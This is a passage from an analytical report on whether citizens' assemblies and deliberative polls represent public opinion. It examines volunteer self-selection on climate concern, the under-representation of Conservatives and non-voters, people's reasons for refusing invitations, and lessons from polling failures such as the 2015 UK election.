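But having the same majority view is a much weaker standard than having the same distribution of opinion. If 90% of members and 55% of the public favour a measure, both groups would pass it, even though their support differs by 35 percentage points. The surveys also mostly covered measures that the convention had adopted. They could show that the public disliked one of these measures, but could not easily reveal popular ideas that a less committed group would have proposed instead.

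The data have other weaknesses, most of which Fabre's team acknowledge. Members answered after the convention had opened, so their mandate to cut emissions and the first day's conversations with experts and other members may already have affected their answers. This is a particular problem for the questions about trust, because a day among friendly strangers could easily raise people's confidence in random citizens, and so could the wish to believe in a project they had just joined.

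The researchers included questions on values because the setting was less likely to affect the answers. A day's discussion of climate policy is unlikely to change people's minds about obedience in children. The mandate called for social justice, yet members were slightly less in favour of redistributing wealth than the public was. Self-selection, or the shortage of less educated members, explains this better than the setting does.

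Timing also affects the data on public opinion used in the comparison. The team's first survey of the public ran in April and May 2020, more than six months after members had answered and during France's first COVID-19 lockdown. Some of the national polls were closer in time to the members' answers, including one on climate attitudes from October 2019.

The largest omission is party politics. The researchers could not obtain members' voting records or left–right positions, so it is unknown whether the convention had too many Green voters or too few far-right supporters. Among people who had heard of the convention, 49% thought it unrepresentative, and two-thirds of those believed it contained too many environmentalists or government supporters. Few respondents knew much about the convention, so this is weak evidence about its actual makeup.

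### Whether demographics could explain the gaps

The panels had too few pensioners and non-graduates to meet their quotas exactly, but these shortfalls can explain only a limited difference in opinions. If a panel has 10 percentage points too many graduates, a view held by every graduate and nobody else would be overrepresented by only 10 points. If the view were instead 30 points more common among graduates than among others, which is more realistic, it would be overrepresented by 3 points.

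By the less favourable figures, Luxembourg's assembly over-represented highly educated people by about 10 percentage points. That could explain only a few points of the 26-point gap on jobs and the environment. The public survey included too many Luxembourg nationals, which could likewise explain only a small part of the gap. Several small imbalances could add up to a large gap only if they were all closely tied to opinion and shifted the results in the same direction.

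The gaps imply that people with different opinions took up seats at very different rates. If a share $p$ of the public and a share $m$ of members hold some view, then people with that view took seats at

$$\frac{m(1-p)}{p(1-m)}$$

times the rate of everyone else. For Austrians who were very worried about climate change, this comes to about 4.3. For people in Luxembourg who put the environment before jobs, it is about 3.2, even on the reading that makes the gap smallest. In the invented example of graduates and non-graduates, where a panel with the correct education profile was 15 points too worried, the corresponding ratio was 1.9. The assumption there that worried people volunteer twice as readily as others now looks rather cautious, at least for climate change.

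These ratios cover every step from the invitation to the first questionnaire, so they include any change of mind along the way and any effect of the quotas. They also come from national assemblies that received a lot of press attention. Paulis and colleagues report the same lean in Germany's climate assembly, and add that selecting members on climate concern did not entirely remove it in Britain. None of these evaluations found that members' climate opinions matched the public's on every topic. The closest matches were on single topics, such as the severity of climate change in France and the government's record in Austria.

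Far less is known about local assemblies, which make up 47 of the 74 in Griessler and colleagues' collection. Most have 20 to 50 members. With 40 members and an evenly divided public, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so an evaluator could easily miss a 10-point skew in a single assembly. Pooling results from many local assemblies would solve this problem if their organisers asked the same questions.

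### Topics other than climate

France's next national convention, on end-of-life care, is the closest comparison. It met for 27 days in 2022 and 2023 under the same host. According to the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, the host reused the climate convention's criteria for reflecting the diversity of French society. In the question quoted in Hoibian, Albérola and Taboury's evaluation, the prime minister asked the 185 members whether the existing framework suited people's different situations or needed to change.

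France's second citizens' convention, on end-of-life, matched the population less closely than one might expect from a second attempt. In *Citizens' Convention on End-of-Life (France, 2022–2023). Volume 1* (2025), Apouey, Pénigaud and Santoro found that the convention reflected the population well in sex, age and region, but had too many highly educated people, managers and residents of large urban areas, and too few people from disadvantaged groups. They conclude that it was not really representative of the general population. Apouey also worked on the study that called the climate convention broadly representative, so a stricter researcher probably doesn't explain the harsher verdict.

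These findings concern the members' social position. They would imply a skew on assisted dying only to the extent that views on it vary with class and education, and the arithmetic above limits that effect too. Self-selection by opinion might also work differently for assisted dying than for climate. A climate assembly usually asks how a country should do more, so someone who thinks climate policy already goes too far has little reason to give up several weekends. On assisted dying, committed supporters and religious opponents might both be eager to attend. If they volunteered at similar rates, the panel would have too many people with strong views but roughly the right balance between the two sides.

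Luxembourg's assembly weakens that explanation, because the wording of its question was also open. It asked whether the country was "able and willing to do more" about climate change before asking how. Opponents of further action could have come to argue that it was not, but few did.

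## Party support, political interest and trust among assembly members

A panel can match the public's concern about climate change and still have too few supporters of one party. This seems to have happened in Herefordshire, a rural English county, where the organisers balanced the panel on climate concern as well as demographics.

### Recruitment in Herefordshire

Herefordshire Council declared a climate emergency in 2019 and later commissioned an assembly on how the county should respond to climate change. It met online in January 2022. The Sortition Foundation wrote to 14,400 random addresses, a fifth of them in deprived areas, and 520 people registered (3.6%). A lottery with quotas picked 48, who each received £300. These figures come from Participedia's *Herefordshire Citizen's Climate Assembly* (2023), a case study by University of Southampton students that drew heavily on the foundation's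 own selection report.

Among the volunteers, 73.8% were very concerned about climate change, compared with 34% of the people selected. About one in ten of those selected were "not very concerned", and another one in ten were "not at all concerned". If 34% was also the public's share, very concerned people registered at about 5.5 times the rate of everyone else. The quota could correct this imbalance because the pool had enough unconcerned people to fill the seats reserved for them. Climate Assembly UK's pool did not, although it was much larger.

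A resident, Frank Myers, still complained about the assembly in a letter to the Hereford Times, reproduced in Equality by Lot's *Another Herefordshire citizen council letter to the editor* (2023). He objected that almost 90% of members had "preconceived concerns about climate change" and that the council would not name them. The blogger YG reposted a reply from Tom Lord, the foundation's director, in *Sortition Foundation answers criticism regarding the Herefordshire Climate Assembly* (2023). Lord agreed that people interested in a topic are more likely to volunteer, and said the registration form asked about climate change for this reason. He said over 80% of members had prior concerns because the same was true of the population, according to national statistics. He added that the foundation had reserved a fair number of places for less concerned people and had no position on what should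 be done about climate change.

This is good evidence against the charge that the organisers let enthusiasts fill the assembly. It is weaker evidence that the members matched Herefordshire, because the statistics were national and the county is more Conservative than the country. If the county's residents were less worried than the average Briton, a panel that matched the national figures would have been more worried than they were.

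The views of the dropouts are another uncertainty. About 37 of the people selected, or 79%, were very or fairly concerned, but only 41 members attended. Myers's figure would be about right if nearly all the dropouts were unconcerned, while Lord's would be closer if they were a cross-section of the group.

### Testing for missing Conservatives

Lord's reply did not cover party support, and the foundation reported figures for other traits but not for party. In *Are local Climate Assemblies politically representative of the macro-public they represent*, Coxcoon (2024) sent members a follow-up survey about their political identity and compared the answers with the political makeup of the county. Coxcoon found significantly fewer Conservative voters than a politically representative assembly would have had.

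The comparison used a hypergeometric test, which gives the chance of getting so few Conservatives if someone had picked the members blindly from the county. Suppose the county has $N$ voters, of whom $K$ are Conservatives, and $n$ members answer the survey. The chance that at most $k$ of them are Conservatives is

$$P(X\le k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The numerator is the number of ways to choose $i$ Conservatives and $n-i$ other voters, and the denominator is the number of ways to choose any $n$ people. A very small result means chance is a poor explanation for the shortage.

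UK Parliament's *2019 General Election* page gives the Conservatives 30,390 of 49,646 votes, or 61%, in Hereford and South Herefordshire, one of the county's two constituencies. In a hypothetical survey of 20 members, 7 are Conservatives, whereas a draw that ignored party would produce about 12 on average. The chance of such a draw producing 7 or fewer is about 1.6% (1.12% for exactly 7, 0.36% for 6, 0.09% for 5 and about 0.02% for fewer than 5). This is below the 5% threshold that researchers conventionally use for statistical significance.

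With 9 Conservatives instead of 7, the chance rises to about 10.5%, so the test would not rule out luck even though the group would be 16 percentage points short of Conservatives. In a survey this small, only a large shortage is statistically significant, so Coxcoon's result suggests that the shortage among those who answered was substantial.

But the people who answered may not be typical of the assembly. In the invented survey, 21 of the 41 members who attended did not reply. If 13 of them were Conservatives, about the same share as among local voters, the whole assembly would have had 20 Conservatives, where a blind draw would average 25. The chance of drawing 20 or fewer is about 7%, so the result would no longer be significant. Conservatives who felt out of place at a climate assembly might well be less willing to answer a researcher's questions afterwards.

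Self-reported party support is also an imperfect measure. The Conservatives lost support nationally after 2019. If researchers compare members' later answers with an earlier election result, members who have since left the party will make it look as if the organisers recruited too few Conservatives. An election result also describes only voters, and 31% of the electorate in this constituency did not vote.

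Coxcoon's recruitment data cover three more recent panels on climate themes. In all three, Conservative voters volunteered less often than supporters of left-leaning parties. This consistent pattern is stronger evidence than the follow-up survey, because recruitment data do not depend on who answers a survey after the event, and deliberation cannot have changed the volunteers' politics.

### Why a quota for climate concern did not fix party support

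Conservatives in Britain tend to be less worried about climate change than supporters of other parties, so a quota for concern should bring in more of them. How many more depends on whether Conservatives volunteer as readily as other people with the same level of concern.

Suppose 34% of a county's residents are very concerned about climate change, and that Conservatives make up 40% of this group and 70% of everyone else, or 60% of the county overall. Suppose also that, at any given level of concern, Conservatives volunteer at half the rate of other people. If 73.8% of volunteers are very concerned, as in Herefordshire, about 33% of the pool will be Conservative. A quota that matches the panel to the county on concern, by giving the very concerned 34% of the seats, raises the Conservative share to 44%, which is still 16 points below their share of the county.

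Education may have contributed. It was not among the seven traits on which the foundation reported, which were gender, age, ethnicity, disability, area deprivation, urban or rural residence, and climate concern. Volunteer pools usually have far too many graduates, and in 2019 British graduates were less likely than other people to vote Conservative. If a panel had 20 percentage points too many graduates, and Conservative support were 25 points lower among graduates than among others, that alone would lower the party's share of the panel by 5 points. An education quota would have been worth having, but it could not have closed a gap of 15 or 20 points.

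It is harder to tell whether the topic or the process puts Conservatives off. All four of Coxcoon's panels were about climate, so they do not show that Conservatives would avoid a panel on housing or social care. In *A quantitative analysis of politically right-leaning residents' attitudes to climate assemblies*, Coxcoon (2025) also ran an original survey and found that political identity affects both people's willingness to join an assembly and their views on how it should be designed. This suggests that the process matters too, and Coxcoon questions the assumption that standard recruitment is politically neutral.

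The same thesis warns against treating the right as a single group. Conservatives resisted rural climate policy more out of national identity and a wish to protect the countryside, while supporters of Reform UK, a party to the Conservatives' right, resisted it more on ideological grounds. Organisers who set one quota for right-leaning people could fill it with Conservatives and hear little of the Reform position.

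### Panels balanced by vote

Organisers can set a quota for past votes directly. Official results, often available for the local area, provide a benchmark that most opinions lack. This partly answers the objection from Fabre's team that organisers lack a source for opinions as reliable as the census.

The best-known British example is the Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, which a team led by the Constitution Unit at University College London ran in Manchester in September 2017. Its organisers balanced members by their vote in the 2016 referendum as well as by demographics. Of the 50 members, 25 had voted Leave, 22 had voted Remain and 3 had not voted. Leave voters were 53% of the members who had voted, compared with 52% in the referendum.

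The assembly represented non-voters much less well. About 28% of the registered electorate did not vote in the referendum, which would correspond to 14 of the 50 seats, but only three members said they had not voted. Some non-voters may have claimed to have voted, as people often do in surveys, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Three citizens' juries on health inequalities, held in Glasgow, Liverpool and Manchester in July 2016, had a similar shortage of non-voters. Ipsos MORI recruited the jurors on doorsteps and in the street, using a target profile that included political views and attitudes to public health. *Public understandings of potential policy responses to health inequalities* gives the 2015 votes of 56 jurors: 19 Labour, 12 Scottish National Party, 9 Conservative, 6 Green and 1 Liberal Democrat. The other 9 (16%) had not voted, compared with about a third of the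 national electorate. The low Conservative figure is not evidence of a skew, because the three cities lean left and national party shares are a poor benchmark for them.

A vote quota also does not account for differences among people who voted the same way. A Leave voter who will spend two weekends discussing trade and immigration with strangers may be more open to compromise than one who refuses. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017) describes an American case that hints at this. Goidel and colleagues found that a public forum in Louisiana attracted people who were more ideologically moderate than the population and placed more value on discussion. Such a panel could have the right balance between left and right but too few people at either end.

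### Why people refuse

In the study of refusals that Spada and Peixoto cite, Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had turned down invitations to three Belgian panels. The G1000 brought 704 people to Brussels for a day in 2011, while the country's parties were failing to form a government. The G100 was a weekend meeting in the municipality of Grez-Doiceau, and the Climate Citizens Parliament met for three weekends in the Belgian province of Luxembourg. None of the panels paid participants beyond covering their costs.

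About 3% of the people invited to each panel accepted. In Grez-Doiceau, volunteers phoned 115 randomly selected residents and only three attended. The other 44 participants came through friends, family and advertising.

People most often refused because they preferred to spend the time on family or work, had another event on, or doubted that the panel would have any effect. Scheduling clashes probably do little to skew the panel's opinions, since they can happen to people of any view. Some people who mentioned a clash were disappointed to miss the panel, though others admitted that it was a convenient excuse.

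Other reasons relate more closely to politics. Some interviewees felt unqualified, such as a construction worker who was willing to give an opinion on a new roundabout but not on the organisation of social security, one of the G1000's topics. Others disliked speaking in front of strangers, including a retired man whom an audience had once mocked at a local meeting. One woman avoided groups but often signed online petitions, so her refusal did not reflect a lack of interest in politics.

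Another group rejected politics altogether and saw public participation as a way for elites to manipulate people. They saw the G1000 and the G100 the same way, even though the organisers were independent of the government and stressed their grassroots origins. One 64-year-old man described the approach as "let's pretend to listen to the public". Better publicity about a panel's independence may therefore do little to attract people who distrust politics this much.

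Jacquet chose interviewees for variety, so the interviews cannot show what share of refusals each reason explains. But they make it plausible that refusals remove people with little political confidence or trust. Consistent with this, earlier studies that Jacquet reviews found that participants were more interested in politics than the public and more confident in their ability to influence it. These studies also found smaller demographic differences than in traditional political activities, which supports the claim that random invitations broaden participation.

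### Stated willingness and actual attendance

Surveys of the general public are more favourable. In Ireland, Walsh and Elkink found that more than three-quarters of respondents saw benefits in citizens' assemblies, and 54.5% said they would "very probably" take part in one. In *Can citizens' assemblies save our ailing democracies?*, Walsh reports that educated and politically interested people were especially willing, as were people who were dissatisfied with the political status quo, saw corruption in public life, or felt financially worse off than a year earlier. Like Boulianne, Walsh wants organisers to measure attitudes too, so that an assembly on political reform, for example, does not attract only people who are already interested in politics or unhappy with how it works.

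In the United States, Neblo and colleagues (2010) also found widespread willingness to deliberate, but it was strongest among people who were less likely to take part in ordinary party politics. These people seemed to see deliberation as an attractive alternative. Both studies found that discontent can motivate people to take part. Their findings differ more on political engagement, although someone can follow politics closely and still avoid party politics.

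Jacquet reports that people in the American study who had little or no interest in deliberating most often said that they did not know enough, were too busy, disliked conflict, or expected no binding decision. Belgians who had refused a real invitation gave very similar reasons, so surveys may be better for identifying why people refuse than for predicting how many will.

Walsh accepts that some respondents probably overstated their willingness because it seemed the respectable answer. The gap between 54.5% and the Belgian acceptance rate of 3% is very large, even allowing for differences between the countries. If 54.5% of the Belgians invited had been willing, and everyone who accepted was among them, only about one in 18 of the willing would have accepted.

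Because so few of the people who say they would take part actually do, those who attend can differ from those who were willing in either direction. Suppose 60% of dissatisfied people and 50% of satisfied people say they would take part, but only 4% of the willing dissatisfied and 8% of the willing satisfied do. Then 2.4% of all dissatisfied people attend, compared with 4% of satisfied people. The survey would correctly show that dissatisfied people were more willing to take part, even though satisfied people were more likely to attend.

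Support for assemblies is an even weaker guide to attendance. *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023) found that support in 15 Western European countries was strongest among less educated people, those who felt less politically competent and those hostile to political elites. Yet less educated people are usually scarce in volunteer pools, and feeling incompetent was one of the reasons Belgians gave for refusing. Someone can prefer decisions by ordinary people to decisions by politicians and still not want to take part.

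Talukder and Pilet, in *Citizens' support for citizens' assemblies*, found high support among both the politically dissatisfied and the politically engaged, much as Walsh and Elkink did in Ireland. Rojon and Pilet (2021) showed people in four countries descriptions of a local panel and asked separately whether they supported it and whether they would take part. Only about a third of respondents both supported the panel and intended to take part, and this group was more concerned about the environment. That fits the lean in climate assemblies, though the study measured only intentions.

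The evidence on political interest among people who attended is fairly consistent. Luxembourg's members and participants in the studies Jacquet reviews were unusually interested in politics. There is much less evidence on trust and satisfaction. Luxembourg's members were more satisfied with the government than the public was, although the Irish survey might lead one to expect the opposite.

Recruitment may explain the Luxembourg result, since people who approved of the government were probably more likely to answer its open call. An assembly run by the government's critics might attract a different group. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* notes that most citizens' assemblies, including Ireland's, collect no data on members' attitudes at the start, so it is unclear whether the dissatisfied people who told Walsh and Elkink they were willing to take part ever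 did.

A quota for dissatisfied people would not necessarily bring in those Jacquet interviewed. Some dissatisfied people see a panel as a chance to change politics, while others see it as another trick by politicians. Both groups would say they were dissatisfied with the government, so organisers could fill the quota entirely from the first group. To check, they would need to ask volunteers whether they expected politicians to listen, and compare the answers with those of people who had refused to take part.

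## Deliberative polls and the step from interview to attendance

Deliberative polls collect data on the people who stayed away, which most evaluations of citizens' assemblies lack. Researchers conduct the first interview before inviting anyone, so they can compare the opinions of those who came with the opinions of those who stayed at home. *Deliberative polling* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2007) presents this comparison as the way to establish that participants are representative. Everyone answers the same questions before reading any briefing material, which the evaluators of the Austrian, French and Luxembourg climate assemblies could not arrange.

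The comparison covers only people who gave an interview. Anyone who refused to be interviewed is missing from both groups.

How much a difference between the two groups matters depends on how many people stayed away. Griffin, Abdel-Monem and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Participant Representativeness in Deliberative Events*, use a standard formula from survey research. Suppose a company interviews $n$ people and $m$ of them stay away. If a share $p_A$ of attenders and a share $p_N$ of non-attenders hold some view, the gap between the attenders and everyone interviewed is

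$$\frac{m}{n}\,(p_A-p_N)$$

Boulianne describes a Chinese poll on local funding projects in which 235 of the people interviewed attended and 34 did not. The only statistically significant difference between attenders and non-attenders was 21 percentage points. Because so few people stayed away, the attenders differed from everyone interviewed by less than 3 points on that measure. If 34 people had attended and 235 had stayed away, the same 21-point gap would have put the attenders 18 points from everyone interviewed.

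### Manchester, 1994

The first deliberative poll, on crime, began with unusually thorough sampling. Luskin and colleagues drew 40 parliamentary constituencies at random, then a polling district in each, then names from the electoral register. Interviewers questioned 869 people face to face, a response rate of 74%. This group closely matched official figures on age, sex and class. For example, 49% were women, compared with 52% in the census.

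The interviewers offered people a free weekend in a good hotel, £50, a tour of a television studio and the chance to question politicians. Staff then made many phone calls to reassure the undecided. 301 people came, 35% of those interviewed and about 26% of everyone sampled.

The researchers had worried that people with experience of crime, or strong feelings about it, would be especially keen to attend. They compared attenders with non-attenders on 102 items and found a statistically significant difference on 14. Chance alone would produce about five, so the two groups were not identical, but nearly all the differences were small. The exceptions were five of the eight factual questions about law and politics, which attenders were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. The researchers called these gaps "fairly modest". By the formula above, attenders were about 5 to 7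 points ahead of the whole interviewed group on these questions.

With groups of this size, a difference on an evenly split question must reach about 7 points to be statistically significant. Attenders could therefore have differed by 4 points from the interviewed group on some opinions without the test detecting it, but a lean as large as Austria's or Luxembourg's would have been obvious. Before the event, attenders averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale of support for stiffer sentences, and a large majority wanted to bring back the death penalty for some crimes, so the event did not mainly attract penal reformers.

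The arithmetic supports Boulianne's view that a bias shared with ordinary polls "accentuates, rather than allays" the concern. Any bias in the original interviews affects attenders and non-attenders alike, so it cancels out when researchers compare them. The difference of 7 to 11 points between the two groups is therefore in addition to any bias from the interviews.

Manchester's high response rate limits how large the hidden bias could be. If the 26% of people who gave no interview differed from the rest by 20 points on some question, the interviewed group would be about 5 points away from the public. With a response rate of 25%, the same difference would put it 15 points away.

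### When opinions on the topic affected attendance

Participants at later events leaned more clearly to one side. In August 2000, participants in a Danish deliberative poll discussed the coming referendum on adopting the euro. *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen* (Andersen and Hansen, 2002) reports the results. Tomorrow's Europe brought people from across the European Union to Brussels in 2007, and *The full results* (Matthews, 2007) compares their opinions with those of everyone interviewed.

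*Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (Hall, Wilson and Newman, 2011) reports on a 2009 energy forum in Boise, Idaho, for which the researchers recruited participants with a postal survey. The forum was not a true deliberative poll, because two of its four groups had no small-group discussion.

| | Answered first survey | Attended | Opinion | Share of all who answered | Share of attenders |
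|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,702 | 364 (21%) | In favour of the euro | 39% | 45% |
| Tomorrow's Europe | 3,500 | 362 (10%) | EU membership is a good thing | 69% | 79% |
| Idaho | 504 | 61 (12%) | Fossil fuels harm the environment | 63% | 76% |

In Denmark, the attenders included too many supporters of the euro and too few undecided voters. Undecided voters made up 24% of the electorate but 18% of attenders, a 6-point shortfall that matches the surplus of supporters. The remaining 37% of both groups were presumably mostly opponents, who were therefore apparently not underrepresented. Men were also overrepresented, at 58% of attenders and 49% of voters. Even if support for the euro had been 20 points higher among men than among women, that imbalance would explain less than 2 of the 6 points, so a quota for sex would not have removed most of the surplus.

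The Danish researchers questioned participants again when they arrived. At recruitment, 52% had fully agreed that joining the euro would help Danish business, but on arrival only 37% did. About half of the participants had moved to a different point on the scale, although only 8% had changed sides. Opinions can evidently shift between the invitation and the first morning, once people have received the briefing material and started paying attention to the subject. This adds to the doubts about the Austrian and French figures, which were collected on the opening day.

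The lean in Tomorrow's Europe was larger, with a 10-point gap between attenders and everyone interviewed on the same question. Matthews also compared participants with the EU's regular Eurobarometer survey, in which only 57% called membership a good thing, but that comparison is less reliable because the two surveys used different answer scales.

Chance could more easily explain the gap in Idaho. With 61 attenders, a 13-point gap is about twice the standard error, and it was one of the two largest among the attitudes that Hall and colleagues compared. The other was in general environmental concern, which 96% of attenders and 88% of survey respondents expressed. The researchers considered the two groups generally similar, but they also found that 21 of the 61 attenders had studied or worked in energy or a related field, which suggests that interest in the subject strongly affected recruitment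 at some stage.

Boulianne considers a Finnish study by Karjalainen and Rapeli the most serious treatment of opinion bias. The study followed recruitment for a 2012 experiment on immigration, from an initial sample of about 12,000 people to the 207 who took part, or 1.7%. An early questionnaire contained 14 items on immigration, so the researchers could test whether opinions predicted who dropped out. Opponents of immigration were less likely to attend, as were people who disliked meeting those with different opinions.

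Age and life situation were stronger predictors, though, and opponents were only slightly underrepresented among the final participants. People in early middle age were especially likely to drop out, probably for lack of free time. The Finnish event was designed to study discussion among like-minded people, so the organisers removed some volunteers. Because the event was not meant to represent the public, its final make-up is weaker evidence about ordinary recruitment than the pattern of who dropped out.

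### Moderates and strong partisans

The Louisiana forum that attracted unusually moderate people was a series of public television discussions about state policy. Goidel, Freeman and colleagues (2008) report in *Who Participates in the "Public Square" and Does It Matter?* that participants were recruited by random telephone dialling and showed the same socioeconomic biases found in other kinds of political participation. The programme covered a new subject each month, including schools, roads, health care and religion, so interest in any single issue probably does not explain their moderation.

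The Louisiana attenders also valued discussion unusually highly. This partly supports an objection to Tomorrow's Europe that Matthews (2007) quotes in *Yet more on representativeness*. Ron Lubensky, a researcher at the University of Sydney, argued that the people who travelled to Brussels would be "the ones who believed in the whole process", while those who thought it a waste of time would stay away and then criticise it as unrepresentative. Organisers can check for this only if the first interview asks for people's views on deliberation as well as on the topic.

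America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, was much larger than the Louisiana discussions and had a stronger design. The researchers drew registered voters from a survey panel run by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, and randomly assigned them to an event group or a control group. According to Participedia, 2,741 people in the event group completed the first questionnaire, and 526 of them (19%) took part.

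Because the control group was randomly assigned, it included both people who would have gone to Dallas and people who would have refused. Its first answers therefore provide a benchmark for self-selection, and its later answers show how opinions changed without the event. In the control group, 1,101 people completed the first questionnaire, but only 844 completed the second.

The organisers' account on PolicyEd describes the participants as demographically and politically representative of registered voters. Many strong supporters of each party seem to have come to Dallas, although balance between the parties does not guarantee this. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, classed 26 of the 47 policy proposals as extremely polarised at the start. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans at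 opposite ends of an 11-point scale. So many proposals would hardly have met this threshold if most participants had been moderates. The most committed partisans may still have been somewhat scarcer than in the electorate.

### Where in recruitment the differences arise

Griffin and colleagues divide recruitment into steps at which a group can become less representative of the public. Some people are missing from the list that organisers sample from, some do not answer the survey, some decline the invitation, and some accept but do not attend. The researchers studied two one-day events on the city budget in Lincoln, Nebraska. For the first, in 2008, interviewers phoned random landline numbers.

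| Lincoln, 2008 | City adults | Answered survey | Agreed to attend | Attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged under 35 | 39% | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| Aged 55 or over | 26% | 46% | 47% | 65% |
| No education beyond high school | 31% | 18% | 17% | 8% |
| Men | 50% | 46% | 52% | 65% |

The group's makeup changed little when people declined the invitation. It had become much older and better educated by the time people answered the survey, and it changed again when only 51 of the 102 people who had agreed to come attended. The last column is imprecise because so few people attended, but attenders were significantly older, better educated and more often male than those who dropped out at that point. Organisers who looked only at who accepted the invitation would have missed both changes.

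The Lincoln surveys did not measure policy preferences, but they included three questions about trust in the city government. People who accepted the invitation gave much the same answers as those who declined. In 2008, attenders were less convinced than no-shows that officials had residents' best interests in mind. That was the only significant result among 12 comparisons across the two events, and it was based on 60 people, so it may well be due to chance.

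For the second event, in 2009, the organisers put the survey on public websites and let anyone answer. Griffin and colleagues conclude that this cheaper method performed as well as random dialling, because both produced attenders who were older and better educated than the city as a whole. But although both surveys underrepresented people with no education beyond high school, the web survey did so much more. They made up 4% of its respondents, compared with 18% of those who answered by phone and 31% of the city.

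Idaho is the clearest case of attenders resembling non-attenders while differing greatly from the public. Hall and colleagues posted their survey to 2,000 randomly selected residents, and a quarter replied. Of the respondents, 79% were men and 39% were over 65, compared with 51% and 10% of the population. Attenders closely resembled respondents as a whole, so almost all the demographic skew had arisen before anyone decided whether to attend.

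### Random sampling compared with quotas on volunteers

The ratio used earlier for climate assemblies gives a rough comparison of the two methods. Danish supporters of the euro attended at about 1.3 times the rate of other people interviewed. The ratio was 1.7 for supporters of EU membership and 1.9 for Idahoans who thought fossil fuels harmful. In the climate assemblies, it was about 3.2 for people in Luxembourg who put the environment before jobs and 4.3 for very worried Austrians. On a question that divides the public evenly, a ratio of 1.7 would produce a panel split 63 to 37, and a ratio of 3.2 would produce one split 76 to 24.

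But the two sets of ratios concern different topics, and climate change may attract a more one-sided group than the euro does. In Idaho, the gap in general environmental concern implies a ratio of 3.3, as high as Luxembourg's, although that figure depends on the two or three attenders who were not concerned. None of the studies here used both recruitment methods for the same topic in the same place, so they cannot show that random sampling alone produced the smaller leans.

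Most citizens' assemblies also send their invitations at random, but the best deliberative polls get a much larger share of people to accept. About a quarter of everyone sampled for Manchester took part, compared with about 4% who typically accept an invitation to a deliberative panel. Leans were also smaller at the events that brought in more of the people interviewed. Manchester attracted 35% of them and had few differences, Denmark attracted 21% and had a 6-point lean, and the two events that attracted 10–12% had leans of 10 and 13 points. Four events on four topics are too few to establish a rule, and Idaho's share is artificially low because the researchers kept some willing people at home as controls. But the pattern is consistent with the idea that persistent recruitment brings in people who care less about the topic.

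A random sample has little of this advantage if few of the people approached take part. In Lincoln in 2008, only about 7% of the households that interviewers tried to recruit would have provided an attendee, after adjusting for the respondents they never invited.

Quotas match the population more closely on the traits they cover. Climate Assembly UK matched its education target to within about 2 points, while the Danish poll had 9 points too many men and the 2008 Lincoln event had almost nobody under 35. Organisers could combine the methods by interviewing a random sample, following up with reluctant people and then applying quotas to those who accept. The main obstacle is the expense of interviewing. To bring 301 people to Manchester, organisers first had to complete 869 face-to-face interviews, each lasting more than half an hour.

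## What survey panels show about matching the census

Nobody knows exactly how many Austrians were very worried about climate change when their assembly met. The evaluators could only compare one questionnaire with another, and some people may have ignored both. Pollsters' estimates can often be tested more strictly, because an election or an official count later provides the true figure.

Pollsters match their samples to the census by filling quotas, as assembly organisers do, or by weighting the results so that answers from underrepresented groups count more. Both methods fail if the people who respond think differently from others with the same demographic traits.

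### Polls with the right demographics and the wrong result

In the 1948 US presidential election, Gallup's final forecast put Thomas Dewey 5 points ahead of Harry Truman, who won by more than 4. The other main national pollsters also expected Dewey to win. Their interviewers had quotas for traits such as age and sex, but chose whom to approach within each group. Investigators blamed this freedom, along with the pollsters' decision to stop interviewing weeks before the vote. Pollsters then began interviewing until the day before an election, according to *Polling Accuracy* from the American Association for Public Opinion Research.

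British pollsters had a similar failure in 2015. On average, their final polls had the Conservatives and Labour level on 34%, but the Conservatives won by 38% to 31%. The industry commissioned an independent inquiry led by the survey researcher Patrick Sturgis. *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* (Sturgis, Baker and colleagues, 2016) explains that all the pollsters had used quotas and weights, typically for age, sex, region, social grade and working status.

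The inquiry team ruled out most possible causes. Postal, overseas and unregistered voters made no detectable difference, and a late swing could explain at most one point of the error in the Conservative lead. Better turnout predictions would not have helped either. When the team counted only people who later said they had voted, the polls it could check still ranged from a Labour lead of 2.1 points to a Conservative lead of 0.5.

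Some pollsters questioned their respondents again after the election, and the Conservative lead among them was still far too small. Two academic post-election surveys found leads of 6 and 7 points. Their interviewers visited randomly chosen addresses, returning repeatedly until someone answered, and just over half of the people selected took part. Both groups of respondents were describing votes they had already cast, so the difference in results most plausibly came from who had responded.

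Sturgis and colleagues treated the academic surveys as if they were quota polls, keeping only the people interviewers had reached on the first visit and applying the usual demographic weights. In one survey, a 6-point Conservative lead became an 8-point Labour lead. In the other, the Conservative lead fell from 7 points to between 1 and 3. People who were at home and willing to talk straight away were more likely to vote Labour than others of the same age, sex and region. This supports the idea that persistent recruitment reduces skew, which the comparison of deliberative polls could only suggest because each event had a different topic.

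The polls also had the wrong mix of opinions within demographic groups. They had roughly the right number of people aged 45 to 64, for example, but substantially underestimated the Conservative lead among them. In three online polls, the over-65s included too many people under 70 and nobody aged 90 or more. That imbalance was harmless because the Conservatives were about equally far ahead among younger and older pensioners.

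Sturgis and colleagues doubt that there is one missing trait that would have fixed the polls. If some Conservatives refuse polls because they think of voting as private, their politics directly affects whether they respond, and no combination of other traits will fully correct for it. Organisers of a climate assembly face the same difficulty when people decline because they are not worried about the climate.

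Most of the pollsters in 2015 also weighted by past vote or party identification, so their polls do not test demographic matching alone. The errors were also small for an assembly. Underestimating Conservative support by 4 points would leave a panel of 100 with four too few Conservative supporters, a gap that ordinary chance could produce. The inquiry is good evidence that matching the census can leave a skew, but larger errors on other subjects better show how big the skew can be.

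### Which traits to match

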